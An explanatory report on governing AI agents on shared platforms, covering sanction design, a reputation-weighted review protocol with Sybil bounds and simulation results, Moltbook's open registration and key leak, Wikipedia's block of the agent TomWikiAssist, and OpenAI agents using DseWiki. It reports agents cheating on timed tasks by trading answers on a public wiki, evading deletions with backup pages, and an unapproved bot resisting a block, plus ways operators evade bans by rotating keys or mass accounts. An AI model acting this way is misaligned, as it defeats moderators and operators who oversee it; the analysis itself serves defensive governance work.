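The usual remedy is to separate the identifier from the key, as websites separate usernames from passwords. The Colony, a network for agents, gives each account both a username and an API key. It also checks that the agent has saved the key, which matters for stateless agents. If the agent doesn't send back the key's last six characters within about 15 minutes, the platform releases the username. For local trials, Ken, a knowledge base for agents, accepts a fixed key that nobody can revoke. It refuses that key over encrypted connections and has operators issue tokens with limited rights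 instead. In Commonwealth, a knowledge base that teams host themselves, staff issue each agent an identity and a key, and can void a leaked key.

Separation also raises the question of who may ask for a replacement key. The thief has the old key too, so having it doesn't prove that someone is the operator. The platform needs another way to recognise the operator, such as an email address or a second secret that the agent never handles.

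A dishonest operator could also claim a leak to disown her agent's violations. If the platform deleted violations whenever an operator claimed a leak, every operator could use the same excuse. With an append-only history, moderators can instead leave the old entries in place and add a note accepting or rejecting the claim. Johnson's protocol already lets moderators similarly reclassify an agent's past behaviour when they discover that it was malfunctioning.

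### From a warning to a ban

As an agent's violations accumulate, it receives a warning, then a limit on how much it can do, then a suspension of some privileges, and eventually a ban. Coordinated voting and abuse of the system count for much more than violations of content rules. Only recent violations count towards the next step, so a few scattered errors shouldn't lead to a severe sanction.

Johnson took the idea from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that communities with long-lasting arrangements tended to start with mild penalties and increase them for repeat or serious offences. A farmer who paid a small fine for taking water out of turn learned that others had noticed, but wasn't driven out over one lapse.

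Those communities also had clear boundaries, another of Ostrom's principles. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the canal, and a farmer with two fines couldn't come back as a new farmer with none. An agent with disposable keys can do this by changing keys. Graduated sanctions then have a disadvantage compared with an immediate ban, because each new key starts again at the lenient first steps. If Dana changes keys after every warning, Finch never reaches the second step.

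Johnson holds agents and operators responsible for checking the rules and their own sanction status. A stateless agent can rely on this check instead of memory. Dana could have Finch's program check the status at the start of each session and add any restriction to Finch's instructions. An operator who wants to evade sanctions can use the same check to decide when to change keys.

Johnson gives two reasons for notifying operators at the higher levels: many agents run as managed services, and under the EU AI Act the deployer is responsible for an agent's behaviour, however autonomous the agent is. The platform needs only a working address to send a notice, so it can reach Dana at both of her addresses without knowing that they belong to one person.

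Johnson proposes *quarantine* for agents that misbehave because of a bug. Quarantine reduces an agent's voting weight and moves its contributions to a low-priority queue, but doesn't count towards a ban. The system uses the pattern of errors to distinguish malfunctions from attacks. Random failures, such as duplicate submissions or votes that follow no pattern, suggest a malfunction, while systematic bias related to chunk quality, such as regularly voting for bad chunks, suggests an attack. An operator can also start the quarantine by reporting that her agent is broken. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

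Without the time limit, an attacker could keep avoiding a ban by making an agent's errors look random or by reporting a malfunction whenever a ban was near. The attacker still gets one extra period of leniency per key.

Finch doesn't fit either description. Its false citations aren't random, since they appear in well-formed articles that all favour the same client, and Finch isn't trying to damage the knowledge base. A system that studies behaviour might not notice anything wrong. Johnson's *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), the companion survey to the protocol, screened 160 papers on platform governance, trust systems and collaboration between agents, and drew nine design considerations from them. Its central finding is likewise that judging conduct can't deal with "hallucination debt", the false material that builds up when agents invent things, so somebody has to check the claims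 against outside sources.

This finding is in some tension with the protocol. Johnson has arbiters judge conduct and not correctness, which is one of the survey's considerations. Ordinary reviewers may still reject a chunk as inaccurate or unsourced, but only if it goes to a vote. Unless the topic is sensitive, a chunk usually goes to a vote only if someone objects to it.

### How many new accounts can outvote the trusted ones

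Johnson bounds what an operator can gain by running many accounts. Every new account starts with the minimum weight, w, so m new accounts have a combined weight of m × w. To gain more weight, an account must earn a promotion through contributions that honest reviewers accept, or attract trust from outside the group.

The paper doesn't fix w, so suppose that it is 0.1 and that five trusted agents with a weight of 1 each vote against a chunk. If Dana's new accounts all vote for it, the total is 0.1m − 5. With the thresholds from Johnson's tests, the result depends on m as follows:

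| Dana's accounts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 47 or fewer | −0.3 or below | Chunk fails |
| 48 to 55 | −0.2 to 0.5 | Arbiter decides |
| 56 or more | 0.6 or above | Chunk goes live |

In general, Dana needs at least (W + 0.6)/w accounts, where W is the combined weight of the agents voting against her. Her two hundred accounts could outvote 19 trusted agents. Hiding the votes doesn't help, because accounts that all follow Dana's instructions don't need to see how the others voted.

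Johnson acknowledges that agent identities cost almost nothing to create, so a large enough m can exceed the influence of the trusted agents, and that waiting in Tier 0 is only a weak barrier to a patient attacker.

The bound also conflicts with another of Johnson's rules. Only accounts in Tier 1 or above may review chunks, yet the bound counts votes from accounts in Tier 0. If a platform enforces the review rule, 56 new accounts have no votes and the chunk fails. The danger then begins when Dana's accounts reach Tier 1, where their weight is no longer the minimum. At a weight of 0.5 each, twelve would be enough to overrule the same five agents. The platform's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get twelve accounts promoted, and the bound doesn't measure how hard that is for an agent that can write correct, trivial chunks all day.

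For this reason Johnson also calls for limits on how fast anyone can create identities, registration costs for operators, and software that looks for suspicious patterns. Hivebook, a wiki for agents that promotes reliable contributors automatically, allows ten registrations an hour from one IP address. Dana could get 56 accounts there in about five hours, or sooner if she used several addresses. Hivebook also limits each key to 30 new entries and 60 votes an hour, but ten keys together can post 300 entries.

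### The simulation

Johnson tested the protocol with 100 simulated agents. They were simple programs with fixed types of behaviour, not language models:

| Type | Moderate test | Stress test | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 25 | Votes according to quality |
| Lazy | 15 | 10 | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10 | 20 | Manipulates votes |
| Broken | 10 | 10 | Fails intermittently |
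| Strategic | 10 | 15 | Exploits the rules without breaking them |
| Sycophantic | 10 | 10 | Copies the reviewer with the highest reputation |
| Adaptive | 5 | 10 | Builds trust, then abuses it |

Each run lasted 500 rounds, with two new chunks per round and five reviewers per chunk. Half the chunks were good, 30% mediocre and 20% bad. Johnson ran every configuration 30 times with different random seeds. His main measure was precision, the share of accepted chunks that were good.

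| Configuration | Precision, moderate test | Precision, stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent decides everything | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

The protocol beat majority voting in both tests, and its lead nearly doubled under stress. Almost one in five accepted chunks still fell below the quality threshold.

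Johnson then removed one part at a time. Without hidden votes, precision fell by 8.2 percentage points in the moderate test and 8.6 in the stress test. Without reputation weights, it fell by 3.2 and 6.9 points. Discussion before voting made no significant difference, though the simulation modeled it only as a boost to the accuracy of participating agents.

Removing the sanctions changed nothing, because no agent in any run received even a warning. Johnson says the reputation weights may have neutralised bad agents before they accumulated enough violations, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. The second explanation seems more likely given the settings. Each round had two chunks with five reviewers each, so 100 agents shared ten votes. In the 50 rounds over which violations counted, an average agent cast only about five votes and submitted one chunk, so few agents had time to build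 up a pattern of offences.

The reported false-positive rates are hard to reconcile with this. Johnson defines the false-positive rate as the share of honest and broken agents sanctioned at the second level or higher. He reports 3.3% in the moderate test and 6.8% under stress, which would be about two agents per run. If no agent reached the first level, both rates should be zero. The rates are the same in the version with sanctions removed, so they must count something other than sanctions, perhaps agents that the software flagged as suspicious. The paper doesn't explain this, and the rates aren't evidence that the sanctions would spare honest agents.

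The simulation didn't test re-registration either. The same 100 agents took part in every round, so none could leave with a bad score and return with a fresh one. A useful next test would let malicious agents change keys whenever their score fell below 0.5, while honest newcomers also joined.

The simulation also made it harder for attackers to concentrate their votes, because it drew five reviewers at random for each chunk, with some agents more likely to be chosen than others. If the odds had been equal, the 20 malicious agents in the stress test would have held three or more of the five places in only about 5% of votes. Under the protocol itself, any agent in Tier 1 or above may join any review, so Dana could send all her promoted accounts to the one vote she cared about.

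Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X add context to posts. Majority voting matched the programme's own decisions 99.1% of the time, and the protocol matched them 98.9% of the time. The protocol did better on notes with few ratings and worse on notes with more than 200. This suggests that reputation weights are most useful when there are few reviewers, which is also when a few extra accounts can most easily swing the vote.

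### What exists so far

Johnson is building the protocol into AIngram, an open-source knowledge base for agents. The protocol paper describes this work as still under way, but *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes AIngram itself as operational, with agents proposing chunks and others reviewing them before they go live. The wider design has separate reputation scores for contributing and for policing.

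In that earlier paper, Johnson tested the part of AIngram that decides which agents are notified of new chunks. An agent declares its purpose and how it handles data, and the system withholds chunks whose contributors have ruled out that use. In one test with 1,000 chunks, this filter stopped all 78 notices that would have broken a contributor's conditions. The filter works only if agents describe themselves truthfully. Johnson lists monitoring, audits and reputation-based privileges as possible remedies but had implemented none of them. Even with all of them in place, an agent that had lost its privileges for lying could register a new key and make a new declaration.

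The software that moderates discussions is more developed. Agorai, the conversation platform that AIngram uses, includes a moderator program called Keryx that opens rounds, sets time limits and detects when agents go in circles. Version 0.7 also limits request rates and controls what each agent can see. Its feature list includes no reputation scores or graduated sanctions, and its developers plan to add an audit trail after version 1.0.

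## Moltbook: a network where agents could register without limit

Moltbook let anyone add as many agents as they liked, whereas Johnson's simulation kept the same 100 agents throughout. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the social network in late January 2026, and most of its agents run on OpenClaw. It works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment, vote and collect points called karma, while people may only watch.

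### How an agent joined

Moltbook publishes its instructions for agents in a *skill file*, which an owner tells her agent to read. An early copy on Playbooks, a directory of such files, describes how to register:

1. The agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description of what it does.
2. Moltbook sends back an API key, a claim link and a verification code.
3. The agent passes the claim link to its owner.
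4. The owner posts a verification message on X, and Moltbook activates the agent.

Anyone could get a name and a key for an agent by sending the first request, which required no login. Only the public post tied the agent to a person, or at least to an X account. The January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) let each X account claim one agent. In a later copy of the skill file, hosted by LM Studio, owners also verify an email address before they post.

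Moltbook limited how much each account could do, but not the number of accounts. Smithery's *Moltbook*, another copy of the instructions, lists limits of one post every 30 minutes, 50 comments an hour and 100 requests a minute. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop.

An unclaimed agent had a name and a key and counted towards Moltbook's advertised total. Sources disagree on whether it could post. According to the skill file, an agent would be activated only after its owner's message on X, while *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. The best evidence is in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It reports 106,916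 X accounts linked to the 108,490 agent profiles in its data. If about 98.5% of those profiles had a claimed owner, few unclaimed agents can have taken part.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

At the end of January, Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or 88 agents per owner. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, had also used his own AI agent to register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook's total had passed 1.6 million by early February.

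Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the linked X accounts in their data had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

Neither figure establishes how many people were behind the agents. Most of the accounts counted in the average of 88 were probably unclaimed and never posted. The average is also a poor guide to the typical owner, because one researcher's experiment could have created a large part of the total. If Nagli's agent had opened 500,000 of the accounts, for example, the average for everyone else would be 59.

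The one-to-one pattern is weak evidence too, because Moltbook's rule would produce it even if one person owned many agents. A person who wanted twenty agents needed twenty X accounts, and would look like twenty owners. Among the linked X accounts, the median number of followers was zero, and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Ordinary people may have opened these accounts just to try Moltbook, or a few operators may have created them in bulk.

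The effect of a ban depends on which description is right. Suppose first that Dana runs 88 active agents, each posting every 30 minutes. Together they publish 4,224 posts a day. If a moderator bans one agent, the total falls by 1.1%, to 4,176. The moderator would have to ban 44 to halve Dana's output, and she could register replacements faster than anyone could find them.

Suppose Dana has one claimed agent and 87 unclaimed spares. A ban stops her completely until she claims a spare, which requires another X account. The spares themselves don't help her, since she can get a new key at any time. Returning therefore takes as much money or effort as getting a new X account. In effect, Moltbook relied on another company, X, to prevent re-registration.

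Most owners had little else to lose. The median agent had a karma of 1. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended. Karma was valuable to the few agents that had a lot of it. Among posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma, 95.8% got some response, compared with 54.2% of all posts. But karma was a poor record of good work, since the agent with the most karma had written only four posts.

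### Stolen keys

On 31 January, the Wiz researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook had not set up the database restrictions that make such a key safe to expose, so anyone could read and change the site's data, including the API keys of all 1.5 million agents. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent on the site.

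Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook hid the keys at 23:29. Outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44, and Moltbook closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. It also reset every agent's key, so previously copied keys no longer worked.

Stolen keys, like new accounts, let a person evade bans, but with a stolen key the penalty falls on the account's owner. For example, Dana might copy the key of a popular agent owned by Omar, who has never broken a rule, and use it to advertise her client. If a moderator bans the account, the advertisements from it stop, but Omar loses his agent's karma and followers, and Dana can move on to another stolen key.

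| | Dana registers a new account | Dana steals Omar's key |
|---|---|---|
| Record that readers see | Empty | Omar's good record |
| Limits on new accounts | Apply | Do not apply if Omar's account is old enough |
| Who loses the account after a ban | Dana | Omar |
| What would make it harder | A higher price for new accounts | Better protection and quick replacement of keys |

The ban cannot deter Dana, because she loses nothing by it. Omar also learns nothing from it about how his agent should behave. In other cases, owners might guard their keys to avoid a ban, but here Moltbook itself had leaked the keys.

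Omar's good record makes the theft worthwhile. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of a thief who takes over a popular agent to promote cryptocurrency scams. One agent in the exposed data had 502,223 karma. If new accounts must earn trust slowly, trusted accounts become more valuable to thieves, who can steal one instead of building up trust themselves.

The breach also made the evidence a moderator would need less reliable. Wiz's researchers changed the text of an existing post to show that they could. While that was possible, a rule-breaking post under an agent's name did not prove that the agent, its owner or even a thief with its key had written it. Outsiders could also have altered votes and karma. False claims of a leaked key were therefore hard to disprove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that operators can create or take over fleets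 of agents and then deny owning them.

Moltbook also reportedly had no way to delete an account, although its *Privacy Policy* (2026) acknowledged users' rights under the GDPR, the EU law that gives people a qualified right to have personal data erased. An account's record would therefore be permanent, but it would show only which key someone used, so Dana's advertisements would stay in the history of Omar's agent.

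### Moderation and harmful posts

Schlicht handed part of the moderation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, according to Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild*. The other agents could downvote bad posts and comments but rarely did. About 0.016% of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

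To measure harmful material, they had two experts label 44,376 posts, then used software to label about 2.5 million posts and comments by their similarity to those examples. The software classed 27.6% as harmful:

| Label | Share of posts and comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 17.3% | Appeals to fear, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric |
| Malicious | 7.2% | Scams, leaks of private data, instructions for abuse |
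| Toxic | 3.1% | Insults, harassment, hate speech |

The total depends heavily on the first category, which could include agents play-acting a robot uprising as well as real attempts to manipulate readers. Manik and Wang's earlier study of 39,026 posts found that toxic replies were rare, which is compatible with a toxic share of 3.1%.

The ten worst accounts wrote 141,258 of the 688,418 harmful items, or 20.5%. Moderators could therefore have removed about a fifth of the harmful content by banning these accounts, provided that their operators did not return with new ones. Other agents gave the ten accounts 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

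Six of the ten accounts look very similar. Each wrote between 13,000 and 16,500 harmful items, which made up 63% to 66% of its output. Five of the six also received between 11,000 and 13,500 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not identify who ran them. The pattern could come from six operators using similar instructions or from one operator running six accounts. If one operator ran all six, banning the worst account would have left that operator with five.

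### The limits Moltbook added

On 8 February, Moltbook restricted agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. This was a very short probation. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared new agents in the week before the change with those in the week after it. Multiplying their averages by the number of new agents gives the last row:

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
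| New agents | 24,478 | 68,629 |
| First-day posts and comments per agent | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| First-day posts per agent | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| First-day posts by all new agents | About 92,500 | About 245,000 |

Activity per new agent fell by 88%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues treat as proof that hard limits work. But some of the fall may have another cause, because comments across the whole site dropped from a peak of 2.2 million a day in early February to fewer than 10,000 on 11 and 12 February. A limit on new agents cannot explain why older agents also commented less.

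The limit affected posts much less. New agents each wrote almost as many posts as new agents had before the limit, and there were nearly three times as many of them, so their total posts rose by a factor of 2.6. A limit on each account cannot keep the total down if the number of accounts can grow freely.

Moltbook may not have enforced its post and request limits on every account. The average of 3.57 posts on the first day exceeds the permitted three, though the researchers may have counted the first day differently from Moltbook. The busiest persistent agent in their data performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, whereas a limit of 100 requests a minute would allow one every 0.6 seconds.

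Later in February, Moltbook made agents solve an arithmetic puzzle, disguised in scrambled text, before a new post became public. The puzzle was meant to keep people out, since a language model can read the text faster than a person. It didn't connect one account with another. A single program can solve the puzzle for any number of accounts, which is the weakness Douceur identified in tests of computing power. A person can also pass the puzzle to a language model and post the answer. According to LM Studio's copy of the skill file, trusted agents don't have to solve it.

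Zerhoudi and colleagues judge the puzzle a failure because the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% after the skill file introduced it on 25 February. But while posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629, the share that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If unverified posts stayed hidden, the puzzle kept most of the extra posts out of view. However, the researchers could still collect those posts through Moltbook's public interface, so other agents may have been able to read them too. Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

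Moltbook could also change behaviour without punishing anyone. Agents that follow its skill file download a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. Around 1 March, Moltbook added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posts per day fell by 48%. Only four days of data follow the change, so the fall may not have lasted. But an instruction like this has an advantage over a ban, because an agent that returns under a new name still downloads the same checklist.

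Moltbook's checklist works only on agents whose operators let them follow it, and an operator who has written a program to promote a token has no reason to do so. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community. Such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posting also declined. After 25 February, their share reached 53.1%.

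### After Meta bought the site

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and soon changed who was responsible for an agent's actions. The January terms had made agents "responsible for the content they post" and owners responsible for monitoring them, but the only thing Moltbook could take away from an agent was its account. Under the new terms, users alone are responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, as AiNews reported in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The new terms also state that agents have no legal rights and that users must be at least 13, according to Digital Today.

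The new wording would prevent Dana from blaming Finch, but Meta would still have to find her. In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah praised Moltbook's team for building a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". In mid-March, a user reported that Moltbook had cancelled every API key and that owners had to accept the new terms and pass human verification to get a new one. Such a reset makes spare keys useless, at least until their owner goes through verification for each one.

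Registration otherwise worked as before. AiNews reported in March that owners still needed an X account to sign up, and *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) still described a puzzle that agents had to solve before posting. In early June, Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, were human-verified. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reported that the total had already passed 2.8 million by late February, so mass registration had almost stopped.

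Verification lets moderators ban an agent and also refuse its owner's X account and email address. But if X accounts remain the main proof of ownership, an operator who has several can still return.

### What open registration made possible

Open registration helped Moltbook grow quickly. The number of agents active each day rose from about 200 in late January to more than 15,000 in early February. Most of them had other work, such as managing their owners' email or writing code, and visited Moltbook on the side. A merely curious owner would probably not have paid a deposit or shown identity papers to let her assistant join. Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees applies to such casual visitors.

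Moltbook also let researchers observe a large population of agents outside a laboratory. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human communities, although upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. The evidence on posting limits and puzzles exists only because Moltbook changed its rules while thousands of agents were using it.

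The same openness made the data harder to interpret. Automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens accounted for 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community. People could also post through agent accounts, so researchers could not be sure that a given post came from an AI system.

Most of the benefit didn't require unlimited registration. Nearly all the agents whose profiles Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had a linked X account, while the millions of unclaimed agents mainly enlarged the advertised total. Moltbook could have limited registrations from each network address, as Hivebook does, or deleted accounts that nobody claimed within a week. Either rule would have barely affected a curious owner with one agent.

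## Wikis: blocking agents where anyone may edit

Unlike Moltbook, which Schlicht built for agents, most wikis exist for people, who may edit almost any page and correct one another's mistakes. That works as long as undoing a bad edit takes less effort than making one, but agents can make edits with almost no effort.

Agents edited Wikipedia and DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki, in the spring of 2026. Wikipedia lets anyone edit, but it has rules for automated accounts, volunteers who check new articles, and administrators who can block accounts and network addresses. DseWiki accepted edits without registration, and a volunteer deleted unwanted pages by hand.

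### How Wikipedia admits a bot

People have long used programs called bots on Wikipedia for chores such as archiving discussions and reverting vandalism. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, an operator needs approval for each task before the bot starts work, except for a few test edits on practice pages. The operator describes the task, shows that other editors want it done, and runs a short supervised trial. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, then decides whether to approve it. The operator should already be an editor in good standing who knows the kind of work involved.

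A bot gets its own account, and its user page must name the operator's account. The operator has to repair any damage the bot does. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight, without showing that its edits were bad.

Moltbook issued an agent's key before looking for its owner, whereas Wikipedia first requires an owner who has already edited the site. The owner's earlier edits work like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, because other people benefit from them. This rule is hardest on someone who has a useful bot but no history as an editor.

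The policy also rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, including most spelling corrections, because no operator can foresee every case in which the program would be wrong. An agent that writes whole articles could therefore hardly have qualified.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began creating articles, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, judges one article good enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognised the writing as a language model's. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed first and contacted the account. It replied that it was an AI agent and added a notice saying so to its user page. It ran on OpenClaw and used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

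One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account as an unapproved bot. A guideline at the time also prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch, but the bot rule was easier to apply because the agent had already said it was automated and editors did not have to debate the quality of its work.

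Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, where editors leave each other messages. Within a week Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what it was for. The agent answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator, which nobody had asked for. Somebody posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. An editor who searched the agent's public code found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

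The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint formally because the block prevented the agent from filing it. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page.

The agent then published its side of the story on a blog and on Moltbook. It called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint about being interrogated over whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as a company's chief technology officer. Gizmodo reported that he called the response an overreaction and said he might have suggested the blog posts, so the protest may not have been the agent's idea.

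The stop string failed because it depended on the agent's software, which the operator controlled. Wikipedia's servers enforced the block, so he could not lift it by changing the agent. He could still have registered another account. No second account appears in these reports, but he may have lost interest, or a second agent may have gone unnoticed because it wrote in a less recognisable style.

TomWikiAssist might have lasted longer if it had denied being an agent. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles and ignored warnings. It used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from private homes. Editors blocked that account too, but they had to work out for themselves what it was.

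The operator's name was also a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing one another's identities and nobody could be sure that the agent had named the right man. If editors punished people based on what an agent said, anyone could instruct an agent to misbehave and then name an enemy as its operator.

### A rule about text

On 20 March, Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy that prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite any article content. The old guideline covered only articles written from scratch. Editors may still use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing, and Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) notes that they may use them for translation.

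Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Lebleu, who proposed the change, said it dealt with problems caused by both people and agents. TomWikiAssist had appeared only two weeks earlier, when the debate was already months old, and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* says TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the policy. A more likely reason, given by an editor in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, is that reports about language models were overwhelming the people who handled them. The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

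A rule about text, unlike a rule about bots, doesn't require editors to know whether a person or an agent runs an account. Some editors had wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke, but under the new policy a person who pastes in a generated article breaks the same rule as an agent that posts one. Editors still have to recognise generated text, which will get harder as models write better, and they will sometimes accuse people whose own prose reads like a model's.

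### One operator with several agents

Suppose Dana runs three agents on Wikipedia. The first, Finch, writes articles without approval. The second has approval to repair dead links, and the third has never made an edit. If an administrator blocks Finch's account, may Dana give Finch's work to the third agent?

She may not, under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy (also the 2024 version). A "sockpuppet" is an account that someone misuses alongside another, for example to pose as two people. Under the policy, sanctions apply to "individual editors as people, not to accounts", unless the sanction specifies otherwise, and using a second account to get round a block is a further offence. The bot policy counts each bot as an alternative account of its operator. Finch's work on the third account would therefore also be block evasion, even if the agent using it ran on a different model. The same presumably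 applies if Finch registered the account without telling Dana, because she is responsible for what her bots do.

Administrators who suspect an account of running an unapproved bot should give it a "soft" block, which normally leaves the owner free to edit from another account. The link repairer could therefore keep working if Finch got a soft block. But if Dana kept sending Finch back and administrators blocked her personally, nothing she runs would be allowed to edit, including the link repairer, and readers would lose a useful service because of an unrelated agent.

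To enforce any of this, editors have to connect an operator's accounts. A few trusted volunteers, called CheckUsers, can see which network addresses an account has used, though for privacy reasons they need a specific cause to look. Their tool can reveal a technical link between two accounts, but it can't prove that there is none. Its evidence is weaker for agents, because strangers who rent servers from the same cloud company may appear at neighbouring addresses, and one operator can spread her agents over several companies.

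Behaviour is also weak evidence of who runs an account. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles its most serious disputes, decided in 2005 that editors may treat several users with similar habits as one user when they can't tell which they are facing. This is sensible for people who turn up together in one argument, but with agents, one operator could be blamed for the actions of another who used the same model and similar instructions.

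When editors do link a new account to a blocked person, the rule lets them revert whatever that person adds from it, so they don't have to check each of Finch's articles for invented studies again. Wikipedia also considers an editor banned from the site once CheckUsers have confirmed two further evasions of an indefinite block, and Dana could reach that number in a weekend. She can still open new accounts for free, but they are less useful to her if editors remove their articles on sight. The rule barely affects honest newcomers, because it applies only to accounts that editors have linked to a blocked person.

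### DseWiki

DseWiki was 25 years old and people had edited it 20 times in a decade, so it had no such procedures and hardly needed them. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report that Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on 4 September 2026, describes what happened when agents found the wiki.

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. About 17,000 were on DseWiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web, and OpenAI had meant them only to read websites. They used the wiki to trade answers and advice, which let them cheat.

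The dates below come from the researchers' report and from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first edits, mostly lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and clears the pages |
| 16 June | Agents begin to address each other directly, and make about 13,000 edits over the next week |
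| 19 June | An agent warns that someone is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and makes a copy with a title that starts with "ZZZ" |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last, brief series of edits |

Arbel and colleagues expect capable agents to adapt to penalties. These agents did adapt, but they responded to the deletions by making backups, as they might have for a failing disk. The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so it is unclear whether any of the agents recognised that a person wanted them to leave.

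The warning also shows how agents without memory can learn about a sanction. An agent that started on 20 June had not seen any deletions, but it could read about them on the wiki. In this case, the information helped agents keep their pages and gave them no reason to stop.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, or one for every four or five edits. Blocking names would have achieved very little, because by the time a moderator had blocked a name, the agent using it had probably finished.

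Blocking addresses would have worked better, at least at first, because 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On a busy site, such a block could shut out many legitimate users. Deleting pages kept DseWiki open to everyone, but it received only about two edits a year, so the volunteer could have closed it to editing altogether and inconvenienced almost nobody. However, a volunteer who looks after a dormant wiki may not know where the edits come from, or may not expect them to resume after the first clean-up.

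The researchers think OpenAI probably ended the episode. Agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. They may instead have stopped because their tasks were finished. If OpenAI did intervene, it stopped the agents within a day, which the moderator could not do, because an operator can stop all its agents whatever names they use. OpenAI also had a reason to stop them, since agents that copy each other's answers spoil test results. Dana, who profits from Finch's articles, has no comparable reason to stop Finch.

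### OpenAI's replies

The public heard about DseWiki only in September, when Reuters and the researchers published their findings. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It disputed that the episode amounted to hacking and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

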